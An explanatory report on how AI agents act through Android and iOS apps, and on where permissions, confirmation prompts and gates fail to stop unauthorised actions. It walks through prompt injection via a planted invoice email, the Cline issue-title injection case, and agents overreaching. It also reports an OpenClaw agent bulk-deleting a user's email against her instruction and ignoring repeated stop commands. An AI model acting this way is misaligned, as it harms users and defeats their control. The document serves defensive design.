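# Unauthorised actions by AI agents on phones: permissions, confirmation prompts and how they fail

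## How an agent acts on a phone, and when an action is unauthorised

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing operations for other software to run. On a phone, these are things the owner would otherwise do by hand, such as ordering a taxi, sending a message, paying a bill or deleting an email. Google's assistant Gemini began operating other companies' apps in March 2026, starting with six. Siddiqui (2026) found in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* that the list of eligible apps had grown to 114 by November, though not every app on it worked yet. Apple also gave developers a preview in November of software that lets any iPhone app make its actions available to Siri, and customers were due to get it a few months later, according to ETV Bharat's *Apple Expands Siri AI App-Integration To All Developers* (2026).

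The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names an operation and gives its arguments. A program around the model reads the call, runs the operation and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a reply to the user.

Suppose a phone's owner tells an agent, "Find the plumber's invoice in my email, pay it and text him that it is paid." The agent's first call searches the mailbox and returns an email with an invoice for 84 pounds and a bank account number. Its second call pays 84 pounds to that account, and its third texts the plumber. The user specified neither the amount nor the account. The agent took both from an email that somebody else wrote, and much of what can go wrong with the request stems from this.

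### Four routes to an action

The first route is the app function, an operation that an app's developer declares so that an agent can call it directly. On Android, these are called AppFunctions. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, the developer marks a function in the app's code, a software library generates a file listing all the marked functions, and Android indexes that file. An agent with the right permission searches the index, picks a function and runs it with arguments it chooses. In the plumber example, a messaging app might declare a "send message" function that takes a recipient and a text. In February 2026 Google reported that Gemini was already using app functions for calendars, notes and tasks, but in May it still described the integration as a private preview with trusted testers.

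The iPhone equivalent is App Intents. Apple shows developers how a chat app can adopt a ready-made "send message" format so that Siri can send messages without opening the app. Other companies' agents have more limited access. In a question to Apple, one developer assumed that no app can invoke another app's intents directly, and that such requests go through Siri or Apple's Shortcuts app.

Many apps declare no functions, but an agent can still operate them through screen automation, reading the screen and simulating taps and typing. Android's framework for this, Computer Control, is open only to an assistant preloaded by the phone's manufacturer. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes the process. The assistant requests a session covering up to six apps, and the system asks the user's permission. The apps then run in the background on a virtual display, where the assistant takes screenshots,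 decides the next step and sends taps, swipes or text. It can hand control back to the user, for instance to confirm a transaction. The apps need no code changes. When Siddiqui asked for a meal through Zomato, an Indian delivery app, Gemini left an unrelated settings screen, chose the dish and portion, filled the cart and stopped for him to pay. If a bank's app were on the list, the agent could fill in the plumber's payment the same way.

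An agent that did not come with the phone can use a third route, Android's accessibility service, which is meant for screen readers and similar aids for people with disabilities. Once the user turns on such a service in the settings, it can read what other apps display and press their buttons. An agent built on it works much as Computer Control does, but it acts on the phone's ordinary display, and its access lasts until someone switches the service off rather than for a single task. iOS offers no comparable facility to other companies' apps.

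The fourth route is a remote connector, which links the agent to a company's servers, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. Yan (2026) explains in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that the program hosting the agent connects to an MCP server, requests a list of tools, and then sends calls to run them. No central authority verifies that a tool's name and description match what it does. If the plumber's payment took this route, the bank's server would carry it out without using the bank's app on the phone. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* presents remote MCP servers as a complement to app functions, useful to developers who want to cover several platforms at once.

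A single request may use several routes. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, found that Gemini used a connector for Gmail but operated Uber through its screen. Google's instructions tell Gemini to prefer a connected app where there is one. The route matters for control because an app function or MCP call is a named operation with arguments, such as "pay, 84 pounds, this account", which software can inspect. Screen automation produces only a tap at some point on the display, so software must also interpret the screen to tell a payment from a change of font size.

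### Permission, authorisation and confirmation

A permission is a standing grant, enforced by the operating system, that lets an app use a capability or some data. Authorisation is the user's consent to a particular action for a particular task. An action can easily be permitted without being authorised. A messaging app with permission to send texts can send any text to any number at any time, but the plumber request authorises only one message to the plumber. If the agent also texts the plumber's competitor, the operating system allows it because the permission covers every recipient, even though the user never authorised that message.

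The setting for Gemini's screen automation is a permission in this sense. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists its options as "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow". Someone who picks "Always allow" has let Gemini read and operate other apps' screens, but has not consented to any purchase.

Authorisation begins with the user's request, but requests are incomplete. "Pay it" plainly covers opening the mailbox and reading the invoice, but it leaves open which of the user's accounts should pay and whether the user would still want to pay if the invoice turned out to be for 840 pounds. A confirmation prompt can fill such gaps by asking the user to approve or refuse an action just before it runs. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, a guide for app developers, treats confirmation as a separate duty from limiting permissions.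 An app should hold as few permissions as it can, and it should also require explicit approval before a model's action deletes data, buys something, sends a message or changes a critical setting.

A tap on "Approve" is evidence that the user authorised an action, but it can be poor evidence. If the prompt shows the wrong account number and the user approves without reading it, the payment passes the check without the consent the check was meant to obtain. Yan therefore judges actions in an experiment against the task the participant was supervising, and counts an action beyond that task as overreach even if the participant approved it. The drawback is that people do change their minds, and this standard treats a considered approval of a useful extra action the same as a careless one. But without some standard independent of the prompt, every approved action would be authorised by definition,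 and nobody could measure whether prompts work.

### Four causes

*Prompt injection* is text in a message, page or file that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. In the plumber's case, the email with the invoice also contains a sentence, perhaps invisible to a human reader, that tells the agent to send the money to another account. The attack is possible because the model receives both the user's request and the email as text, and nothing in the text reliably separates instructions from information. Google warns that injected instructions could lead Gemini to place an order without confirmation, change a delivery address or send messages through an app's chat. Krebs on Security (2026) relays a rule of thumb for the related danger of data theft from Simon Willison, a co-creator of the Django web framework. Under this rule, an agent is exposed if it combines access to private data, contact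 with untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, all of which the plumber request needs.

A forged invoice is a related case. If a fraudster emails a convincing bill with his own account number on it and the agent pays it, the user still never agreed to pay the fraudster, even though a person paying by hand might be fooled too. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would miss the email, because it contains false information but no instructions to the agent.

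*Overreach* occurs when an agent goes beyond what the user asked for on its own initiative, without an attacker's involvement. For example, it pays the 84 pounds, notices an older unpaid bill in the search results and pays that as well. Yan contrasts this with AgentDojo, a test suite in which an outside attacker plants the additional tasks. In Yan's experiment, the simulated agent comes up with them itself. The distinction matters because screening incoming text for hostile instructions does not prevent overreach, which involves no such instructions.

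With a *misread request*, the agent attempts what the user asked but gets it wrong. For example, it might pay the plumber's quotation for a new boiler instead of the 84-pound invoice in the same mailbox. Google lists similar errors for Gemini, including tapping the wrong button, choosing a wrong quantity and making a purchase without permission, and tells users that they are responsible for the results. Le Goff describes a mild example from Singh's trial in *Pixel 10 : Gemini prépare les courses à l’écran*. Singh wanted a coffee from an old order, and Gemini put the entire order in the cart. Because Gemini left the payment to him, he could correct the cart before paying. This could also be called overreach, since the agent added items nobody had requested, and the two causes often look alike from the outside. The trial involved one journalist on one phone, so it shows that the error happens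 but not how often.

The last cause is a *caller that should not have had access*. A game on the same phone calls the bank app's payment function and asks for 84 pounds, or a stranger who has got into the agent's controls types the plumber request with a different payee. The agent may work correctly in these cases, or not be involved at all. A recent example on computers involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their mail, calendars and chat accounts. Krebs on Security reported that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, had found hundreds of its administrative interfaces open to the internet. Anyone who reached a misconfigured one could read the agent's stored credentials and pose as its owner. A phone assistant normally has no such web page, but the same problem can arise wherever an app function accepts calls. To address it,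 Android first requires the calling app to hold a permission.

### The confused deputy

Checking the caller stops the game from requesting payments it should not be making. It does not stop the injected invoice, because there the caller is the user's own assistant, which is supposed to have permission to pay. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate power and someone without that power leads it to misuse it. The attacker who wrote the poisoned email cannot pay himself from the user's account, so he gets the agent to do it, and the bank app receives a call that looks entirely proper.

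In early 2026, an attacker put an instruction into the title of a problem report for Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline used an agent to sort these reports, which anyone could submit. Combined with several other weaknesses, this led to an official Cline update that installed OpenClaw on thousands of machines whose owners had not asked for it. The security firm grith.ai, quoted by Krebs on Security, described this as the supply-chain equivalent of a confused deputy, because developers had authorised Cline to act for them and Cline passed that authority to an agent they had never evaluated. Phones do not receive software updates this way, but the plumber's invoice has the same structure, in which an outsider's text reaches an agent that acts with the user's authority.

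Google's guide advises developers to run a model's actions with the user's own rights rather than through an app account with broader access. This stops the agent from reaching other customers' data, but it does little to protect the user from wrong payments. Users can pay anyone from their own accounts, so an agent with the same rights can too. Catching a wrong payment requires comparing it with the user's request.

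### An instruction to the model is not a boundary

An agent can act without approval even when the user has told it to ask first. This happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence group, according to Fortune (2026). Her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), describe how she tried OpenClaw on a small test mailbox, where it behaved well, and then used it on her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting messages in bulk. From her phone, she asked it what was going on, then told it three times in three minutes to stop, while it kept issuing commands. She finally ran to the computer hosting the agent and stopped it there.

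She said the real mailbox was too big. When a conversation grows too long for a model to take in, the surrounding program shortens it, which is called compaction, and she said her instruction was lost in that step. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent later replied that it remembered the rule and had broken it, which fits her explanation badly. That reply is weak evidence, because a model that has just read an accusation can produce a confession whether or not the rule was in its input when it acted. The public record does not settle which account is right.

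Whether the model lost the instruction or still had it and failed to follow it makes little difference to the design of controls. In either case, the rule existed only as text for the model to read, and no other software blocked the deletions. Yan likewise concludes that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Giving the agent access to the mailbox without the right to delete would have protected Yue's messages. So would a gate, which is a check outside the agent that a tool call must pass before it runs. Yan built a gate for MCP tools that sits between the agent and the server and forwards each call, blocks it or holds it for the user's decision. Compaction cannot remove a rule set in the gate, because that rule is never part of the conversation.

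The incident happened on a desktop computer, through commands that phone assistants do not normally have. Gemini's screen automation also puts a "Stop task" button in a notification, so the user can stop it without relying on the model to follow a message. Google writes that Gemini "aims to ask" before it sends a message or changes a delivery address, but does not say there whether anything outside the model enforces the pause. In its own guide, Google tells developers not to rely on the model alone to decide whether an action is allowed.

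## What Android and iOS check when an agent acts

A phone's operating system is the first software outside the model that can stop a tool call. Android and iOS keep apps' data separate and limit which capabilities each app can use. Google and Apple designed these controls for apps operated by a person. Android has since added checks for agents.

### Permissions belong to apps

An Android app lists the permissions it wants in a file that comes with it, but listing a permission does not guarantee that the app gets it. Each permission has a protection level that determines when and how the system grants it, according to a copy of Android's permissions document hosted by AICP, a project that maintains its own version of Android.

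Android's lowest permission level is "normal". Android grants these permissions when the user installs the app, and IzzySoft, an app repository, notes that the user does not see them during installation. "Dangerous" permissions cover personal data and functions that can harm the user, such as reading contacts or sending texts, and the app must ask for them while it is running. "Signature" permissions go only to software with the same developer's signature as the software that defined the permission. For system functions, this is usually the phone's own signature. Related levels cover privileged apps that come with the phone and apps in a particular role, such as the home screen. Some powers, such as drawing over other apps, need "special access", which the user must find and turn on in the settings. Turning on an accessibility service works in much the same way.

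Some permissions let an app skip a confirmation. Android Developers' official list, *Manifest.permission*, defines CALL_PHONE as letting an app start a call without going through the dialler, where the user would otherwise confirm it. An agent with this permission can call any number except an emergency line without asking the user again.

Internet access is a normal permission, so Android doesn't prompt the user when an agent acts through a remote connector. If the agent pays the plumber through the bank's server, the app on the phone only sends data over the internet, as nearly every app does. Any check on the payment has to happen in the agent's own software or at the bank.

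iOS asks for consent resource by resource. When an app first wants the contacts, photos, location or microphone, a system dialog names the app and the resource, and the user can change the answer later in the settings. iOS withholds some powers entirely. An ordinary iPhone app can fill in a text message, for example, but the user has to press Send. An Android app with permission to send texts faces no such step in the operating system.

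Android and iOS both grant permissions to an app rather than for a specific task. One-time grants come closest to being task-specific. Android offers "Only this time" for location, camera and microphone, and iOS offers "Allow Once" for location. These options only limit how long the access lasts, and the app still decides how to use it.

### Following one call

Suppose the bank app in the plumber example declares a "pay" function that takes an account number and an amount. The app's list of functions gives the function's identifier, its parameters and whether it is on by default. According to an earlier version of Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager*, Android indexes the list whenever an app changes or the phone starts.

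The agent then searches the index, where it can find only functions of apps that Android lets it see. A Google engineer's later change, *Update AppSearch visibility for EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission* (Liao, 2025), also requires the caller to be a valid agent. A game on the phone could then neither call the bank's functions nor list them. The change is behind a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on or off, so some phones may not apply it.

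Next, the agent sends a request with the function's identifier and the arguments, here 84 pounds and the account number from the email. A developer who publishes as utzcoz has traced how Android's source code handles the request. Android verifies the calling app's identity and confirms that it may act in this user's profile. If an employer manages the phone, Android also checks whether the employer's policy forbids app functions. It then checks that the caller holds the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission and has access to the bank app, and that the function is enabled. If any check fails, the agent receives an error and the bank's code never runs. utzcoz's account is unofficial, but the current edition of Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager* confirms the two checks that matter most here, on the caller's permission and on whether the function is enabled.

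If all the checks pass, Android connects to a service inside the bank app and hands it the request. Only the system may connect to that service, so the game cannot bypass the checks by contacting the bank app directly.

When an agent calls a bank app's payment function, the code runs inside the bank app with that app's permissions and login, so the agent needs neither itself. This is convenient, but it means the older permissions limit the agent less. A user may have refused to let the agent send texts, but if a messaging app has that permission and declares a "send message" function, the agent can still send a text through that app. What an agent can do therefore depends on the permissions of all the apps it can call.

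*The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) gives Google's example of a user who asks Gemini for pictures of a cat from Samsung Gallery. Gemini calls the gallery app's function and displays the photos it returns. The user can then ask Gemini to text them to friends. Once the gallery app has released the photos to Gemini, it has no further control over them.

Android also logs which agent called which app, when and for how long, and deletes entries after seven days, according to utzcoz. The log has a field for the kind of request, such as a user's query or a scheduled task, and a link back to the conversation. But the calling agent supplies both, so an agent that follows a planted instruction could log the payment as the user's query. The fields utzcoz lists also don't include the call's arguments, so the log could show that Gemini used the bank app on Tuesday morning but not whom it paid.

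### Which agents may call

The rules on who can call app functions have changed several times. Android Authority's *Android 16 could give Gemini the power over apps Assistant never got* (2024) describes two permissions in Google's preview of app functions for Android 16. The ordinary one, EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS, went to the preinstalled assistant. The other, EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS_TRUSTED, went to Android System Intelligence, a system component that must meet stricter privacy rules. Developers could block ordinary callers from their apps, but not trusted ones. A copy of the original code kept by the e Foundation, which develops another version of Android, describes apps as "not able to opt-out" of trusted callers.

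Mak's *Remove EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS_TRUSTED* deleted the trusted permission from Android's source code, and with it the option of admitting only trusted callers. By the end of August 2026, however, the official reference listed another second permission, EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS_SYSTEM, which also lets its holder call other apps' functions. Google's public list of permissions has no entry for it, and the reference does not specify who gets it. It may be the old idea under a new name, but the reference does not make this clear.

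At one stage Android granted the ordinary permission only to privileged system apps. Liao's *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission* reclassified it as "normal", again behind a feature flag, so that any app can get it by requesting it. But to use it, an app must now also be on the device's list of permitted agents, and the user can approve or refuse its access. utzcoz found that the list identifies each agent by its name and signing certificate, so an impostor that copies Gemini's name is rejected. The list can also change without an Android update.

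In practice, few agents qualify. Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions* describes agents as "trusted, system-privileged applications", and Google says that only a limited number of apps and system agents have access to the whole process while app functions remain experimental. An assistant downloaded from an app store can request the permission but can't use it unless the assistant is on the list.

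By default, Android gives a listed agent "always allow" access to an app when the app is installed, and the user has to go to the settings to restrict or block it. Version 37.2 of Android's programming interface lets a developer prevent this automatic access by declaring that the app supports user control. For now, then, the bank's developer decides whether customers must agree before Gemini can call the app. Google plans to ignore this declaration in a future release, presumably so that user control applies to every app.

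Android stores this choice for each pair of agent and app, so a user can let Gemini use the notes app but not the bank app. In the code that utzcoz describes, the user can't allow or block each function separately. A customer who lets Gemini check the balance also lets it pay, unless the bank leaves the "pay" function out or switches it off.

The bank cannot adjust its response according to which agent is calling either, because from Android 17, Android passes the app an empty value in place of the caller's name. Android Developers had already advised apps to treat all callers the same, so that users get consistent behaviour. Withholding the name stops a developer from favouring its own company's assistant, but it also stops a bank from demanding more proof from an agent with a poor record. That leaves whoever maintains the list to decide which agents deserve trust.

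### Gemini's screen automation

Computer Control, the framework for screen automation, requires a stricter permission than app functions do. According to utzcoz, only apps with signing certificates known to the system can hold it, because the agent sees everything on the screens it operates, whereas an app function exposes only what the developer declared. When the agent requests a session, Android checks the user's setting and shows a consent dialog unless it is already "Always allow". Android will not start a session while the phone is locked.

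That last limit may not apply to every kind of screen control in future. Vargas (2026), in *Android’s most powerful app permission*, reported in July that an unfinished Android 17 permission may let trusted apps control screen content on a locked phone, with a clearer warning to the user.

During a session, Android keeps its own permission dialogs off the agent's virtual display, so the agent cannot tap "Allow" on a request for more access. Google promises in *Android's Agentic Future* that Gemini can reach only the apps the user lets it work in. Android's code contains two versions of this limit, and a feature flag selects between them. Under the strict version, the agent can open only the apps named for the session, while under the older one it can open anything except the permission dialogs. The source code does not show which version a given phone uses. Google also said that users would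 be able to turn automation on for individual apps "later this year".

Users can watch Gemini work through a "View progress" button, which opens a live picture of the app, and can take over at any point. A notification that they cannot dismiss stays at the top of the screen while Gemini works. This makes screen automation easier to supervise than an app function, which runs in the background with nothing to watch. But it only helps if the user is looking, and the first version of the feature covered food delivery, groceries and ride-hailing, errands that people would hand over so that they don't have to watch them. Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* reports that a draft warning in Google's app told users to supervise Gemini closely, and remarks that this seemed to defeat the purpose.

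A hard check would matter most for purchases. Google writes that Gemini "is designed to require user confirmation" before it buys something, and McCullough writes something similar about sensitive tasks, but neither statement mentions a check in Android. utzcoz, who matches Google's announcements to Android's code, finds components for the live view and for manual takeover but names none for the purchase alert. The alert could still be a fixed rule in Gemini's software or on Google's servers, where a study of Android's code would not find it.

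Google is also building ways for users to review what agents have done. Mehta (2026), in *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision*, found a new "Agents" page under the privacy controls in a test version of Android. The page is described as listing agents that can "access info or take actions within apps", but it was still empty on 31 August. Google had also not released Android Halo, a status indicator for agents working in the background, or a privacy dashboard showing which assistants used which apps in the last 24 hours. If a user checked such a dashboard the next morning and found that an assistant had unexpectedly used their bank app, any payment it made would already have gone through.

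### Accessibility services

An agent that is not on Google's lists can still ask the user to turn on its accessibility service. The BIND_ACCESSIBILITY_SERVICE permission lets only the system connect to that service, so another app cannot hijack it. The permission does not limit the service itself, which Android does not confine to a few named apps.

Google has made this access harder to obtain. Since Android 13, if a user installs an app from a file outside an app store, Android blocks them from switching on its accessibility access until they lift a restriction on the app's information page. Since Android 14, developers can also mark parts of a screen as sensitive, which hides them from any service that has not declared itself an aid for people with disabilities. A bank could use this to hide its "Pay" button from a general-purpose agent while still letting a screen reader announce it.

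A legitimate accessibility aid needs much the same powers as an agent. Someone who cannot use their hands may rely on a voice-control service to press every button, including the one that sends money. Android cannot distinguish a tap that the person dictated from one that a model chose, so a ban on simulated taps would shut out the people the accessibility system was built for.

### App Intents on iOS

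On an iPhone, the developer of an App Intent sets the conditions under which it runs. One is an authentication policy, which determines whether the action can run on a locked phone or only after the user authenticates. A messaging app might report the number of unread messages at any time but require the phone to be unlocked before it sends a message. The requirement confirms that someone who can unlock the phone is present, so it would stop a stranger from sending a message by talking to a locked phone left on a table.

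The developer can also make the intent request confirmation. The code pauses while Siri or the Shortcuts app presents the question, and the action continues only if the user agrees. Because the pause is in the app's code, the model cannot skip it. The app also has the exact arguments by then, so a banking app can include the amount and the payee in the question.

However, the developer has to write this step. If a shopping app's developer decides that orders under 20 pounds need no confirmation, the intent will not show a prompt for them, and an agent that splits a large order into small ones would never trigger one. Authentication has a different limit, because even if the plumber's customer unlocks the phone and makes the request in person, the email can still supply the wrong account number.

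### What passes the checks

| Route | What the system verifies | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| App function (Android) | The agent's identity and place on the list, its access to this app, any employer policy, and whether the function is on | Where the arguments came from and whether the user wants this action |
| Screen automation (Android) | The assistant's certificate, consent to the session, an unlocked phone and, under the strict policy, which apps it opens | What a particular tap will do and whether the user wants it |
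| Accessibility service (Android) | That the user turned the service on | Whether a person or a model chose the tap, and when the task is over |
| App Intent (iOS) | Authentication, if the developer requires it | Whether the arguments match what the user meant |
| Remote connector (both) | Little beyond the app's access to the internet | That a payment is happening at all |

The call prompted by the poisoned invoice passes every check on the app-function route. The assistant is on the list, the user has given it access to the bank app, and the function is enabled. Only the account number is wrong, and Android doesn't check it against anything. Calls that result from overreach or a misread request also pass, because they too come from the trusted assistant.

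The system can check more than who is calling. With "Ask every time", the consent dialog for screen automation appears once per session, so the user approves something close to a task. But that approval comes before the agent has opened the mailbox, when nobody yet knows the amount or the account. An App Intent's confirmation comes later and can show both, but only if the developer wrote one.

Android is also moving towards linking function calls to conversations. Version 37.2 adds a way to associate a function call with an "app interaction session". This link could eventually help Android or the bank compare a payment with the request behind it, but the reference doesn't mention any such comparison. Google has also announced that it is building new safeguards into Android against prompt injection, without describing how they work.

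### When an app refuses an agent the user has allowed

In the cases so far, the phone's maker and the user decide which agents may act, and apps accept that decision. In December 2025 several of China's largest apps did not accept an agent that a phone maker had authorised. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had released a preview of an assistant based on its language model Doubao, which could book tickets, compare prices and place orders by operating other apps. The assistant works at system level and needs authorisation from the phone's manufacturer (Guan, 2025, *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant*). ZTE authorised it on one experimental phone, the Nubia M153, which went on sale on 1 December for 3,499 yuan, about 500 dollars, and sold out.

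Two days later, some owners were logged out of WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* quotes the message they received about an "abnormality in the login environment". The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users to disable the assistant before continuing. Restrictions then spread to Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and Tencent's game Honor of Kings, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025).

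It is less clear how deliberate this was. Tencent denied taking direct action against the phone. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) says the assistant imitated human taps, which set off security controls that the apps already had. That would fit Tencent's denial, at least for WeChat. But Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* reported on 6 December that Taobao and other Alibaba apps refused logins even when the owner opened them by hand. If that is right, those apps were reacting to the phone itself, since there were no simulated taps to detect. ManilaShaker, however, reported that people could still use Taobao and Alipay manually. The apps' behaviour may have changed between the two reports.

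The apps have a serious security argument. Software that reads a banking screen and taps its buttons behaves like a thief's software, and the bank cannot confirm that the customer agreed to it. The phone's manufacturer had vouched for Doubao, but the bank never agreed to accept the manufacturer's word. Agents can also be unfair to other users, because they can collect rewards meant for people and play competitive games without tiring. The apps also have commercial reasons that have little to do with safety. An assistant that compares prices across shops lets customers skip the adverts and recommendations that earn those shops money, and Tencent and Alibaba both offer their own AI assistants.

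One argument for letting users choose their assistant is that the account and phone are theirs. People may let a relative or an employee order groceries for them, and an app that blocks a customer's chosen assistant makes the customer do the tapping for the app's benefit. If any large app can refuse any agent, the owners of the largest apps could also decide which assistants succeed. ByteDance tried to address part of the security concern by saying that the phone does not store users' activity on its servers or use it for training. That addresses privacy, but it does not help a bank distinguish a wanted payment from an unwanted one.

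ByteDance withdrew its assistant from the most contested uses. Tech Edition's *ByteDance faces growing resistance as Chinese apps block its AI-driven smartphone* (2025) reports that the company confirmed it had scaled the assistant back. Digital Watch's *Growing app restrictions hit ByteDance’s AI smartphone rollout* reports that ByteDance switched off access to financial services, rewards and competitive games, and began working with app providers on clearer guidelines.

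Much of the conflict came from the route ByteDance used. With app functions, a bank can block only agents' payments by simply leaving "pay" undeclared, and its customers can still pay by hand. Google's screen automation is closer to the Doubao case. McCullough promotes it to developers as reach "with zero code", which also means that it can operate an app without the developer's agreement. Google began with a curated selection of apps in a few categories, which may have prevented a similar dispute.

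Security justifies some of these refusals better than others. A bank that asks a customer to turn the assistant off before a transfer is protecting the transfer, and the customer loses only some convenience. If Taobao did block customers from logging in by hand, it went further than the risk of simulated taps required.

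## Sorting actions into allowed, asked about and forbidden

The operating system's checks do not establish whether the user wants a particular call to run. A gate can handle many calls with standing rules, which are set in advance for a class of actions. An "allow" rule lets the call run without a prompt, an "ask" rule has the user decide when the call comes up, and a "never" rule blocks it. Putting too many actions under "allow" lets harmful calls through, and putting too many under "ask" overwhelms the user with prompts. A "never" rule blocks the action even when the user wants it.

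Phone designers faced this problem before agents existed. *How To Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) proposed guidelines for choosing how a phone should grant each permission, and its preliminary evaluation indicated that this approach would show users fewer warnings. With agents, tools that directly modify outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026, according to an analysis by Stein of 177,436 published tools, cited in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026).

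### What makes an action risky

An action that the user can easily undo needs less protection than one they cannot, but reversibility comes in degrees. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) worked with 12 experts from a large technology company to classify the reversibility of actions in mobile apps, expanding their initial three levels to five. A user can switch off dark mode instantly, while other actions take several steps to reverse. Some allow those steps only for a limited time, as when a messaging app lets people retract a message within two minutes. For others, the way to reverse the action depends on how far it has progressed, so a customer can simply cancel an order before it ships but must return the goods afterwards. The last level covers actions that the user cannot reverse without outside help, such as deleting an account that only customer service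 can restore.

Reversing an action does not always reverse its consequences. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a company that withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it. If the agent texts the plumber "paid" and the payment then fails, a second text can correct the first, but he may already have crossed the bill off his list.

Another factor is whether the action reaches beyond the user. Archiving an email affects only the owner of the mailbox, whereas a text reaches another person and a payment moves money. The sensitivity of the data matters separately, because an action can be risky without changing anything. Reading a bank statement doesn't alter the account, but it gives the agent financial information that a later action could pass on.

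Another test is whether the task requires the action. Paying the plumber does not require deleting his email. This test addresses overreach directly, but it is the hardest to write into a standing rule because the rule is written before the task is known.

The last consideration is how much the user could lose. A mistaken payment of £8 is an annoyance, but one of £840 may leave the user unable to pay the rent. Similarly, deleting the only copy of a photograph is a greater loss than deleting a duplicate.

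No formula combines these tests. For actions the task requires, a reasonable starting point is to allow those that can do little damage and ask about those that could cost money or affect someone else. Actions that are hard to reverse and that the user rarely wants an agent to take can be forbidden. Google's advice to require approval for every message, purchase and deletion is easier to implement, but it requires the same approval for a text to the user's sister as for a text to a stranger.

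### The same tool with different arguments

A single rule for a messaging app's "send message" function must be too strict for texts to saved contacts or too lax for texts to numbers that the agent found in an email. Texting the wrong saved contact is usually just embarrassing, but texting a number from an email could give private information to whoever planted the number there.

Developers can avoid some of this by offering narrower tools. Google recommends a tool that reads one type of setting over one that can run any command. Android Developers' *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* advises that even if an app can read the whole address book, it should give the model a tool that finds one person by name. A user can safely allow that tool without a rule about its arguments, because no argument makes it return the full list.

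The risk of a call also depends on what the agent has already read. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains MCP, points out that the danger of a tool for searching email depends on which other tools the agent has. As one remedy, it discusses treating a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted content and requiring more approvals from then on. In the plumber example, the session would become tainted as soon as the agent opened the email. Since many errands begin with an email or a web page, a strict version of the rule would require approval for nearly everything that followed.

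### Labelling tools by their consequences

Few users could write a rule for every tool, and the names of tools often reveal little about their effects. Yan's answer is to sort tools by consequence, so that one rule about spending covers every tool that spends. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and derived three dimensions from them:

- Action type covers what the tool can do, such as read, create, modify, delete, send, spend, run code, control a physical device or handle credentials. A tool can have several types.
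- Data sensitivity records whether it handles health, financial, location, identity or personal-communication data.
- Externality records whether it affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world.

Three people then labelled 120 of the tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. They agreed closely with one another, so the categories are clear enough for people to apply.

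Yan also tested whether a language model could label the tools from their names, descriptions and parameter lists. Yan used 20 of the labelled tools to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The model's set of action labels matched the human set exactly for 69.0% of those tools. Agreement rose to 90.0% on a looser measure, which requires the main action to be right but allows missing or extra secondary labels. Agreement was 77.8% for data sensitivity and 86.9% for externality. On all 120 tools, exact agreement on actions was 72.5% for the model and 43.3% for a search for words such as "delete" and "send", though that comparison includes the 20 tools used for refinement.

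The gap between 69.0% and 90.0% matters because rules can depend on secondary labels. Suppose a tool books a taxi and also sends the user's phone number to the driver. If the model labels the tool only as spending, the main label is right, but a "never" rule on sending will not apply.

The opposite mistake, labelling a harmless tool as dangerous, causes an unnecessary prompt or a blocked action. Yan measured both kinds of error by simulating a "never" rule for each action type. The gate failed to stop 14% of the tools of the forbidden type and stopped 4% of the others.

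When several rules apply to a tool, Yan's gate follows the strictest. When no rule matches, or the model fails, returns an invalid answer or reports low confidence, the gate asks the user. Asking about low-confidence labels reduced the share of forbidden tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that were interrupted from 4% to 7%. The gain was small because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, and most of the wrong labels were above it. Action labels also varied between runs for 5 of 10 difficult tools that the model labelled 10 times each, but for none of 10 clear ones.

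Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. The error rates may not apply to phones, because the collection leans towards developer and database tools and the test set was intentionally hard. Ordinary phone functions may be easier to label. But Yan did not test misleading descriptions, which an attacker would have reason to write. A phone maker that admits only a limited number of apps could have people check the labels, as Yan did for the actions in a separate experiment with users.

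### How people classify actions on a phone screen

Zhang and colleagues asked 15 people to operate a virtual iPhone and record actions that users would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent, such as changing account details or sending a message. Annotators then rated each action by how much control they would want. They were content for an agent to act automatically in 26.8% of the 209 complete recordings, wanted to confirm the action in 49.3%, and would insist on doing it themselves in 23.9%.

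The strictest of these ratings differs from "never", because a person who wants to delete an account may accept the agent's help in finding the right page but still want to press the final button. Android's screen automation already lets an agent return control to the user, so "do it yourself" could be a fourth setting for actions that people want done but would rather not delegate.

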